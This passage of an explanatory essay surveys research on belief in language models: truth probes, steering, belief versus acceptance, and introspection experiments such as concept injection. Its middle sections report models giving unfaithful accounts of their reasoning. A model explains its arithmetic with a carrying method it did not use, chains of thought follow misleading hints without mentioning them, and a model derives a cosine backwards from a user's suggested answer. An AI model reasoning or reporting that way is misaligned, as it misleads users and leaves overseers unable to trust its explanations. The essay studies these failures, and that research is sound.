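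This is much better evidence than a probe's score, but the shift might affect only the model's choice between the words "True" and "False", and not how it uses the statement in other tasks. To rule this out, researchers could make the same change before asking the model to plan a train journey to Paris. If the route changed to match, the altered state would be functioning more like a belief.

*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It studies retraction, in which a model says that an answer it has just given was wrong. The researchers trained a probe to predict correctness on datasets unrelated to retraction, and took its output as a measure of the model's momentary belief. Models retracted an answer only when the probe indicated that they "believed" it to be wrong. Steering a model towards this state made it more likely to check its answer further and to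 retract it. The probe's output also often disagreed with what the model knew, as measured by simple factual questions, so a model could have the right answer available and still treat a wrong one as correct.

Here the behaviour is more than a choice between two labels, and the probe was not trained to predict it. But the state might be less specific than a belief that the answer is false, since a general signal of uncertainty would also lead a model to check its work. A case where the model represents a wrong answer as false, with no uncertainty, would distinguish the two, because there would be a reason to retract the answer but not to check it.

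Whether a truth direction affects the output also depends on how researchers find it. One common method subtracts the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when Marks and Tegmark used this direction as a classifier, it did worse than an ordinary trained probe on the Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, but about as well on those with 13 and 70 billion.

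*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several methods on 16 models and three datasets. Probes that sorted statements into only two classes performed well on activations from the last token, but substantially worse on activations from every token. The study concludes that these probes had found proxies, which are directions that partly reflect truth and partly reflect spurious correlations. A method called sAwMIL, which also allows for statements that are neither true nor false, performed better. At the strongest setting, steering along its truth direction had an effect of 0.439 on the study's normalised scale, compared with 0.155 for the difference between the average activations of true and false statements. Two directions that both separate true statements from false ones can therefore differ almost threefold in their influence on the output. A probe may rely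 on activations that correlate with truth but have little effect on later layers.

### Testing all four conditions together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four conditions to language models. The title refers to attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each gather information from other tokens. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual heads, and steered the models along the directions the probes had learned.

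| Condition | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes applied across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Probes trained on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across domains |

The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes according to some standard philosophical accounts of belief. One is minimal functionalism, an undemanding version of the view that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

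The moderate coherence is the most awkward of these results for anyone who wants to ascribe beliefs. Suppose a calibrated probe, one whose probabilities match how often it is right, gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.4 to "Paris is not in France". These probabilities add up to 1.3, whereas a coherent believer's would add up to 1. The fault may lie with the model or with the probe. If the model is incoherent, its decisions should also vary with the wording, but they may be consistent if the probe is at fault. Herrmann and Levinstein do not require perfect coherence, since people's beliefs are not fully coherent either.

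The finding about uniformity is also limited, because a probe trained on many subjects at once can find a direction that works for all of them. It would be better evidence of a single representation of truth if a probe trained only on cities succeeded with arithmetic. Reliable effects from steering are evidence of a belief only if the behaviour changes in the way the belief's content would lead us to expect, because almost any large change to a network's activations will change its output somehow.

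### From truth probes to a record of thoughts

David Chalmers describes a more ambitious programme in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. Much research on language models' internals either traces circuits, which are processes such as a chain of attention heads working together, or looks for features that stand for concepts. But if the concepts for killing and for humans are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The system's attitude to a proposition matters too, since a system that believes banks often refuse loans to members of some group is very different from one that has this as a goal.

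The programme's central challenge is "thought logging", or building a tool that records all of a system's most relevant propositional attitudes over time. Truth probes are far from doing this, because they classify sentences that a researcher supplies, and a log would also have to identify propositions the system was using that no researcher had thought to test. According to Chalmers, researchers have also paid little attention to attitudes other than belief and knowledge.

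Chalmers includes not only ordinary attitudes such as belief and desire but also "generalized propositional attitudes", which may involve map-like representations and need not belong to a mind. In his example, a thermostat may represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal that it be 70, although it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. This makes the programme easier to begin, but it also lowers the standard for attributing an attitude. We could learn a lot about a system's processing from a log of such attitudes without learning whether the system believes anything.

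Chalmers compares the project to radical interpretation in philosophy. In 1974 Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. In Davidson's version, the interpreter could use only Karl's behaviour. Researchers who have a language model's weights are in the position Lewis imagined, because they know all the numbers but still have to work out what they mean.

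Researchers looking for beliefs in a model's activations need a theory of what gives an inner state its content, which philosophers call a psychosemantics. Without one, a researcher who has found a direction that separates true sentences from popular myths cannot say whether it represents truth, agreement among experts or something else that the dataset does not distinguish from these. More data can separate these properties, but researchers still need a theory to determine which of the properties a state correlates with is the one it represents.

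### Whether models satisfy the theories of content

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have representations according to all the leading theories. They consider five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- An inner state must carry information about the world. Probes trained on Othello-GPT, the model that learned a board game from lists of moves, identified whether squares were black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, or about one square per board of 64.
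- The state must help to cause the system's behaviour. When researchers alter activations, models' outputs change.
- Reasoning with such states should follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on the models of the world that language models seem to build.
- The representations should mirror the structure of what they represent. In some models, the relations among the representations of colours or directions resemble the relations among the colours or directions themselves.
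- The states should result from a selective process, as biological traits result from evolution. Training adjusts a network's weights to reward accurate predictions.

They argue that language models meet the condition that each leading theory of representation treats as sufficient for having representations, so if any of these theories is correct, language models have representations. An advantage of this argument is that we don't need to know which theory is correct.

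The best reply is that the argument establishes much less about any particular state. The evidence comes from different models and different states, so it does not show that any single state meets all five conditions. The theories may also give the same state different contents. Suppose a state carries information about both whether a sentence is true and whether people often write it. On a theory based on selection, the state's content depends on which of these helped the network during training, and a network trained to predict text might have benefited more from tracking what people write. The theories could then agree that the state represents something but disagree about whether it represents truth.

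Goldstein and Levinstein think that nearly every theory of belief requires dispositions to act in addition to representations, and they examine whether chatbots' outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They find some suggestive evidence in games but consider it inconclusive.

### Cappelen and Dever's hidden module

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that language models have beliefs and desires, on the grounds that the models answer questions and make suggestions. They do not think this conclusion requires research on activations. According to Friedman and Duede, Cappelen and Dever argue that mechanistic results are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting a model's mental states.

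Their argument uses a thought experiment about a "Chomsky module", named after the linguist. The module constrains what the brain does but is not directly involved in its neural circuits. Cappelen and Dever's reasoning seems to be as follows:

- Techniques that record neural firing can detect only what takes part in the firing.
- The Chomsky module does not take part in it, but we cannot explain how the brain works without mentioning the module.
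- So these techniques can miss something that we need in order to explain how the brain works, and similar techniques can miss a language model's mental states.

The weak point is the comparison with a language model. If the module affects what a brain does, it must at some point affect what the neurons do, and a sufficiently thorough experiment could detect that effect. In a language model, the weights and the input text fix the probability of every possible next token, leaving only the random choice among tokens. Apart from that choice, nothing can affect the output without changing the activations or weights. A mental state that affects a model's output must therefore be realised in the network, in its input text, or in both.

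But such a state could be realised in a pattern spread so widely that no current probe would find it, like the beliefs that Ramsey and colleagues could not find in their small network. So the argument gives a reason not to conclude that a model lacks a belief just because a search failed. Cappelen and Dever are also right that finding a mechanism is not enough, because a researcher still needs some account of belief to tell which mechanisms realise beliefs.

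### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede think that mechanistic research can produce important results, but that researchers should study behaviour first. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described in 1992. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. For example, a host who expects about half of her guests to come may accept that all of them will when she orders the chairs.

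We can reconstruct their argument in four steps:

- Beliefs and acceptances both guide what a system does, both occur in many domains, and both have to be fairly coherent.
- They differ in how they respond to change. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptances vary with the stakes.
- Current probes classify sentences by their truth and do not test how a state responds to different stakes.
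- So current probes cannot show that a state is a belief and not an acceptance. To find out, researchers have to observe the system in a variety of contexts.

This is a good objection to relying on the four conditions alone, because an acceptance could meet all of them. For example, a model instructed to assume that every museum is closed on Mondays might apply the assumption accurately, consistently and in every city.

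This objection is weaker against looking inside the model, since researchers can change the stakes and record the activations in the same experiment. They could ask a model to plan a visit to a museum that is probably open, and vary how bad a wasted journey would be. The model might advise against the visit when the stakes are high. Its behaviour alone wouldn't show whether it now treats the museum as closed, or gives the same probability as before that the museum is open and is being more careful. If the probe's output stayed the same while the advice changed, the state would be acting like a belief. If the output changed with the stakes, the state would be acting like an acceptance. Friedman and Duede say that designing a dataset for such a test would be a research task in itself, but this practical difficulty doesn't show that the test is impossible.

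Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the directions researchers describe as a model's beliefs are also sensitive to context, and examined where in a model the probes' predictions depend on related earlier sentences. This sensitivity could mean that the model updates its beliefs when it reads new evidence, or that it is supposing something for the length of a story. To tell these apart, a researcher could present the same sentence as a news report and as the opening of a novel, then ask a practical question that isn't about the report or the novel but whose answer depends on whether the sentence is true.

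Friedman and Duede also argue that researchers need behaviour to know what to look for. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues about weakly electric fish, which sense objects through an electric field. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field to avoid interfering with the other's. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching fish catch prey, they realised that prey produces signals confined to a small area. They then applied signals of that kind and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

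The example shows that observing behaviour can suggest the right experiment, but observation doesn't always have to come first. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal processing and discovered that it adds numbers using a two-part method, which they could not have inferred from its correct answers.

### What the word "belief" contributes

A researcher who trained a probe to separate true sentences from false ones, without mentioning belief, might consider 80 per cent accuracy a success. Calling what the probe detects a "belief" creates more expectations, for instance that the state should survive a change of wording, combine with other beliefs and guide what the model does. Because of these expectations, researchers treated the collapse in probe accuracy on negated sentences as a failure and looked for better representations.

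The description can also suggest the wrong thing to look for. Researchers first labelled Othello-GPT's squares black and white, as people usually do, and used non-linear probes to read them. Later researchers labelled the squares by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, and found that the network seemed to encode the board linearly. Both descriptions were hypotheses, and measurements showed which one fitted the network better. The concept of belief may need similar revision if models turn out to track truth along two directions, or to have states that are partly like beliefs and partly like acceptances.

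Calling an internal state a belief does not make it more likely to be one. Two researchers with the same measurements have the same evidence about the network, even if one calls the state a belief and the other calls it a truth-tracking state. The description is useful because it helps researchers identify which further measurements would count for or against it.

Ascriptions could themselves become evidence if they had a good record. Suppose researchers ascribed 100 beliefs to a model from its behaviour, then found states that met all four conditions for 80 of them. Suppose they also checked 100 propositions they had not ascribed and found such states for 20. An ascription would then be four times as likely when the state was present as when it was absent, so a new ascription of the same kind would multiply the odds that the state is present by four. These numbers are invented, and a real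 record would have to cover many propositions and apply to the kind of model in question.

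## When a self-report is evidence of the state it reports

A language model can also apply mentalistic descriptions to itself. If a user asks how sure it is of an answer, or how it worked the answer out, it will usually reply in the first person. The model learned to write such replies partly from people's descriptions of their own minds.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls these descriptions a playbook for acting like an introspective agent, which a model can follow whether or not it is introspective. Developers then train the model in how the Assistant should talk about itself. In one of Lindsey's examples, a model correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because its developers taught it to. If they had trained a network of a different design to say the same thing, it would have done so too.

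Denials are no more reliable, so a model's statement that it has no thoughts may tell us as little as a statement that it has them. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. The model usually answered, falsely, that it had no such setting, and in some replies it confused the setting with body temperature. Training can also make a model reluctant to discuss its states, as Lindsey found with some older Claude models.

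### What people get wrong about themselves

People also give false accounts of themselves. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when an interviewer asked for their reasons, and almost everyone denied that it had affected them when he asked about it directly.

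Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in such cases explain their choice using a general theory of why anyone would choose a pair of stockings, rather than by observing what caused it. An observer with the same theory would give the same explanation. But they accepted that people know better than observers do what they are attending to, feeling and planning. A shopper can therefore know better than anyone else which pair of stockings she prefers, even if she is wrong about why.

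We can't assume that language models' reports are reliable about the same things as people's reports. We trust people's reports of their plans partly because people usually do what they said they would. We would need separate evidence that models do too. But we have good reason to expect models to repeat human mistakes about the causes of behavior, because their training data is full of the theories people use to explain themselves.

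### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that explained its arithmetic incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 plus 59 is 95 by estimating the size of the sum and separately working out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

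Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such guidance. If so, training produced two separate abilities, and nothing made the explanation match the calculation. The model would presumably give the same explanation if it had memorised the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this explanation as incomplete but not false. That seems too generous. The explanation is right that the last digit comes from the 6 and the 9, but it also mentions carrying a 1, and none of the paths the researchers traced does that. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so they can't completely rule out a hidden carrying step. Even so, the explanation gives us no reason to believe in one, because we would expect the model to give the same explanation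 whether or not it carried a 1.

### Hints that change the answer

Claude gave its explanation after it had answered. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it.

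Barez and colleagues describe an early test by Turpin and colleagues from 2023. The prompt contained multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for a new question, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Much as in the stockings study, their written reasoning never mentioned the position, but argued for whichever option they had chosen.

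Researchers have also found a model working backwards from a hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model can't easily calculate such a cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value that makes the answer 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 to the suggested answer, and when they changed the suggestion, the model's derivation changed to match. By contrast, Anthropic found that when the model had to work out the square root of 0.64, it did use the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written.

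Newer models often produce a long stretch of reasoning that is separate from the answer the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 such models on 498 questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the hint:

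| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 88 per cent of cases, but in their visible answers in only 33 per cent. The models differed a great deal. GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times and never mentioned one in its answer, although words connected with the hint appeared in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts. Models that followed a hint from a professor usually mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer, but they were more likely to leave a leaked answer key out of the answer.

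These percentages are rough. The words Young searched for include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which a model could use without referring to the hint, and a model could also mention the hint in words not on the list. Some of the 10,506 answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint, in which case there was no influence to admit. The method of judging whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint can also change the rate considerably. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 69.7 per cent by one method and 82.6 per cent by another.

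### Incomplete or unfaithful

Omitting a hint does not necessarily make the rest of the reasoning false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short explanation of a network's computation has to omit a lot, so researchers who look only for the hint confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. They tested three small models and found that, when the hint changed the model's answer, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts did not mention it. This share is far higher than in Young's study, probably partly because the models Young tested write much longer reasoning.

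Zaman and Srivastava then generated 128 replies to each question. If *n* of these replies follow the hint and *c* of the *n* mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen replies mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. For one model and a hint from a professor, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent with 16 replies. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the model often leaves the professor out for brevity. When the hint was hidden in the formatting or in data attached to the question, extra replies made little difference.

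A single reply is much less likely to reveal the professor's influence than the figure of 90 per cent suggests. If every reply had the same probability *p* of mentioning the professor, then 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ = 0.9, so *p* would be about 0.13. A user who read only one reply would miss the professor's influence about 87 times out of 100.

They also found that replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, even though none of this reasoning had mentioned the hint. Part of the hint's effect on the answer could pass through reasoning that did not mention it. So a chain of thought can help to produce an answer without being a true account of why the model gave it. In the cosine example, the model multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4, so the line about the cosine was a real step towards the answer, but the model had not calculated 0.8 from the cosine.

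Barez and colleagues agree that faithful reasoning doesn't have to include every computation. They require that its steps matter to the conclusion, that the conclusion depends on those steps, and that the reasoning discloses all the critical causes and follows appropriate standards. A hint that changed the answer is surely a critical cause. If a model chose C with the hint but would have chosen B without it, even a brief explanation of the choice should mention the hint.

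A model's written reasoning is also better evidence of its process on a hard calculation than on a question it could have answered immediately. According to the research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't solve the problem without it, but models also often continue to reason long after they have settled on an answer.

### Three definitions of introspection

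Many philosophers hold that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning they can learn about their mental states in a way that others can't. For example, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that you can tell whether you are hungry without watching what you do. Other philosophers and psychologists think people understand themselves much as they understand others, by applying a theory of how minds work. This disagreement has carried over to language models.

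Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They base this definition on the view that people introspect by applying a theory to themselves. They asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model replied that it had brainstormed, pictured elephants on the savanna and "read the poem aloud several times". It could not have read anything aloud, and they conclude that it was imitating how people talk about writing.

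Comșa and Shanahan also asked the model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether the model's temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called this simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count these correct answers as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which then affected the judgement.

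Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. Suppose someone takes your temperature while you sleep and shows you the thermometer when you wake. If you read it and say you have a fever, your report is accurate and your fever helped cause it, but you have not introspected. Song and colleagues therefore count a self-report as introspection only if the process that produces it is more reliable than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

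Song and colleagues tested this by asking four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Whatever the actual temperature, the models nearly always called it high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. They judged their own temperature no better than another model's from the same information, and did no better than chance at either. Google had withdrawn the Gemini models that Comșa and Shanahan used, so Song and colleagues could not repeat the original test exactly. But their results suggest that the correct answers in that test depended on the sentence's style, so anyone reading it could have given them.

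Lindsey proposes four criteria for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model's description of its state is true.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not just turn the state into words.

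To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines researchers asking a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate neurons that make it output the word "love". The model begins with the ordinary opening "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies "love". The sentence is true in a way, but nothing in the model registered a thought about love before the word came out.

The three definitions give different results for the same reports:

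| Report | Causal link | Privileged access | Four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I read the poem aloud" | No | No | No, inaccurate |
| "I carried the 1" | No | No | No, inaccurate |
| "I am a transformer-based language model" | No | No | No, not grounded |
| "My temperature is low", judged from its own sentence | Yes | No | No, not internal |
| "I am thinking about love", from stimulation | Yes | Probably | No, only turned into words |

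The model may have privileged access in the last case because a reader of the conversation up to that point would see no sign of the stimulation.

One odd consequence of Song and colleagues' definition is that whether a model introspects depends partly on what other people can do. If somebody invented a very cheap and accurate probe for a state, a model that had been introspecting on that state would stop doing so, though nothing inside it had changed. But the definition is useful for deciding whether a report adds to the evidence we already have. Let *R* be the report, *S* the state and *T* the text of the conversation. Someone who has read the conversation learns more about the state from the report only if

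P(*R* | *S*, *T*) ≠ P(*R* | not-*S*, *T*).

If a model judges its temperature only from the style of its own sentence, we could judge it about as well by reading the sentence ourselves. *Latent Introspection* (2026) defines introspection as requiring both that the state cause the report and that the report draw on information unavailable to third parties. Its experiments keep the text the same whether or not researchers have altered the model's activations, so any consistent difference in the reports must come from the model's hidden states.

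### Cause, accuracy and wording

A report can be good evidence of a state even if it does not meet all of Lindsey's criteria. If a model outputs "love" only when researchers stimulate the neurons for love, that output is excellent evidence that those neurons are active, but it is not evidence that the model noticed anything. Similarly, "I noticed a thought about Paris" claims both that the thought occurred and that the model noticed it, and we could have strong evidence for the first claim without any for the second.

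If we change a model's state and its report changes too, the state still may not have caused the report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes this problem, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. It occurs when an intervention produces an accurate report without acting through the state. Suppose we tell a model to think about Paris while it copies a sentence, and then ask what it was thinking about. The instruction might produce activity related to Paris, but the model could answer "Paris" just by looking back at the instruction.

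We should therefore ask whether the state caused the report, whether the report is accurate, and whether it uses the right concept for the state. A report can pass some of these tests and fail others. "I am a transformer-based language model" is accurate and uses the right concept, but the model's architecture does not cause the report. Or suppose a model outputs "I am 90 per cent sure" with each of its answers, and 90 per cent of those answers are right. An internal state may well cause these reports, and the number is accurate. But the state might reflect only how familiar the questions are, in which case "sure" would be the wrong word.

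A false report can still be evidence of an internal state. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Lederman and Mahowald which suggests that models can detect that something unusual has happened to their activations but often name the wrong concept. Suppose researchers add the activation pattern for trumpets in 100 runs, and in 30 of them the model writes that it notices an injected thought about apples. In 100 runs with nothing added, it writes this once. The report is false, because nobody injected a thought about apples. But it is 30 times as likely after an injection as without one, so it makes the odds that the researchers added something 30 times higher. If the model writes "apples" just as often when they inject the pattern for bread or for oceans, the report doesn't indicate which concept they added.

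## Experiments on whether models can report their internal states

The example of the trumpets and apples is invented, but researchers have run many experiments like it. Some only compare a model's reports about itself with its behavior. Others compare the reports with the model's activations, or alter the activations to see whether the reports change.

### Predicting their own behaviour

In 2024 Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour. Suppose two models, A and B, learn from the same record of how A answered questions, and then predict how A will answer new ones. If A does better than B, it is probably using something besides the record. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) report in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that, in Binder and colleagues' experiments, a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model given the same information did.

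Binder and colleagues acknowledge that A could still make its predictions by computing its answer and then reporting the requested detail. Asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to "What is the capital of France?", A could compute "Paris" and output "a". A would then have privileged access, because B might compute a different answer, but A would not need to represent any of its own states. The advantage appeared in models trained on the task, so models without that training may not have it.

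In 2025 Song, Hu and Mahowald tested whether models have an advantage in reporting on their own judgements about language. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), similarity between models largely explained the advantage a model had in reporting on itself. If model A's reports fit a closely related model almost as well as they fit A, and fit an unrelated model badly, then A may do best on itself only because no other model is as similar to A.

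### Choices and stated preferences

Atkinson and colleagues studied whether a model's reports and its choices have a common cause. Using a method that Plunkett and others had introduced in 2025, they trained the model Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 characters with invented preferences. In one example, the model chooses a washing machine for Gregor Samsa from descriptions that list five features, such as noise and price. The correct choice is the machine with the higher score

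U(x) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p₅x₅,

where each xᵢ is the value of a feature on a scale from 0 to 1, and pᵢ is the weight Samsa gives it, from −100 to 100. The weights were random, and the training data contained only the choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model for the weights. Common sense was no help, since Samsa might like noise, and the model could not look back at its earlier choices.

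Early in training, the weights implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report weights. The model could therefore choose correctly well before it could describe its choices.

To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues added an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the network at both stages. They trained only the adapter, on choices for one new character. This gave them 32 pairs of models in which both members chose well but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The similarity averaged 0.34 in the models that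 reported accurately and 0.08 in the others.

In the models that reported accurately, both the reports and the choices depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate models, the reports also depended most on layer 38, but the choices depended most on layer 49. The researchers then switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and tested it on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to reproduce a given share of the adapter's effect.

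Smolin and Wilder could not get this kind of evidence for a shared variable from answers alone. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so we can't tell from a score whether a particular model is reliable. In the main comparison, all the accurate reporters came from one stage of the network and all the inaccurate ones from the other, so some other difference between the stages may explain part of the result.

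It is also unclear whether the reports are about the model. The network may have learned that Gregor Samsa likes quiet machines the same way it learned that Paris is in France. It could then use this fact both to choose for him and to describe him.

### Labels computed from a model's activations

In 2025 Ji-An and colleagues tested more directly whether models can report their activations. They showed a model a series of sentences, each with a label that depended on the model's own activations for that sentence, and had it predict the labels of new sentences. Its predictions were better than chance, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence of introspection.

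Some of the labels came from a probe that separated wrongdoing from innocent behaviour. The probe would tend to label "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" differently from the same sentence with "loved" instead of "hated". A model could therefore predict the labels by judging whether somebody had done something wrong. To test whether the models were doing this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels before training the probe, so that the probe found a direction in the activations with no particular meaning. The models' accuracy then fell almost to the score they would have got by always giving the more common label.

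Ji-An and colleagues had also computed labels from the directions along which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained probes to predict these labels from the network's input vectors, before any layer had processed them. The probes did at least as well as the models.

They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. A model that has learned that the capital of France is Paris reads a text that says it is Rome. The researchers used the model's activations to compute how strongly it represented each answer, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. For the answer it had learned, Llama 3 70B predicted the class correctly 46 per cent of the time. A probe given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", which contain no information about the conflict, was correct 50 per cent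 of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the model was correct 48 per cent of the time and the probe 57 per cent.

These controls remove the evidence for privileged access without showing that models lack it. A person who can tell that she is hungry could not report the combined activity of a thousand randomly chosen neurons, and the task with shuffled labels was similar.

### Ratings of happiness and focus

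Some researchers ask models to rate their own states with a number. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared such ratings with activations in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model had 100 conversations with another model that played the user. After each of the tested model's ten replies, they asked it to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question so that it could not affect the rest of the conversation. They measured the same four states with probes they had trained on replies written under opposite instructions, such as to be happy or sad.

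The ratings hardly reflected the model's state before the question. When a probe's score for the model's last reply was one standard deviation higher, the rating was only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. Over ten turns, average ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the probes' scores for those states fell.

The association was stronger, at 0.09 to 0.33, when the researchers read the probe at the start of the answer to the question. By then the score had typically moved 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of an ordinary reply, which means the stronger association is with a score that the question had already changed. A question about the length of the last reply moved the score just as far, so the mention of feelings does not explain the shift.

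Steering along the probes' directions changed the rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. The average difference between steering up and steering down was 0.9 to 2.1 points. The activations therefore seem to help produce the rating. But Martorell and Bianchi also steered the two smallest Llama models along 20 random directions, and the probe's direction had a larger effect than all the random ones in only four of eight cases.

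The ratings were not specific either. A rating was most closely associated with the probe for its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and we would expect 8 if all four probes were equally likely. In a more sensitive comparison, though, ratings were slightly more closely associated with the right probe than with the others. The models' ratings of themselves were also closely associated with their ratings of the user.

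Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure the emotion a text expresses rather than a state of the model. If so, the ratings did not match even the tone of the reply the model had just written. They also note that the probe's score after the question comes from the same computation as the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to output. Ratings did not match earlier states more closely as model size increased up to 27 billion weights, but larger models might do better.

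### Injecting a concept

With concept injection, researchers do not need a probe to tell them which state the model is in, because they have put it there themselves. Lindsey used the following procedure on nine Claude models:

1. Record the model's activations for "Tell me about bread", just before its reply, and subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector for bread.
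2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Steer the model with this vector at a chosen layer and strength, from just before the question to the end of the reply.
4. Have another model grade the reply. It counts as a success if it is coherent, says that there is an injected thought, names the right concept, and says that it has detected something before it names the concept.

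The last requirement prevents the model from noticing that it keeps writing about bread and concluding that somebody has injected bread.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials with 50 randomly chosen words when the injection was at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, and at a suitable strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. A weak injection usually led to a denial, while a very strong one took over the reply or garbled it. After an injection of "ocean", one model denied any injected thought and then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

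No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. Correct detections occur in 20 per cent of trials with an injection, so a correct detection multiplies the odds that the concept was injected by at least 20/3, or about 7. The absence of one lowers the odds only to about four fifths of their previous value, because 80 per cent of trials with an injection also lack a correct detection.

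The injected vectors did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", which is evidence against the idea that they make it more likely to say "yes" in general. Lindsey also tested whether the model might claim to detect a thought because this gives it an opening to write about bread. Lindsey told the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing, so it had an opening either way, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

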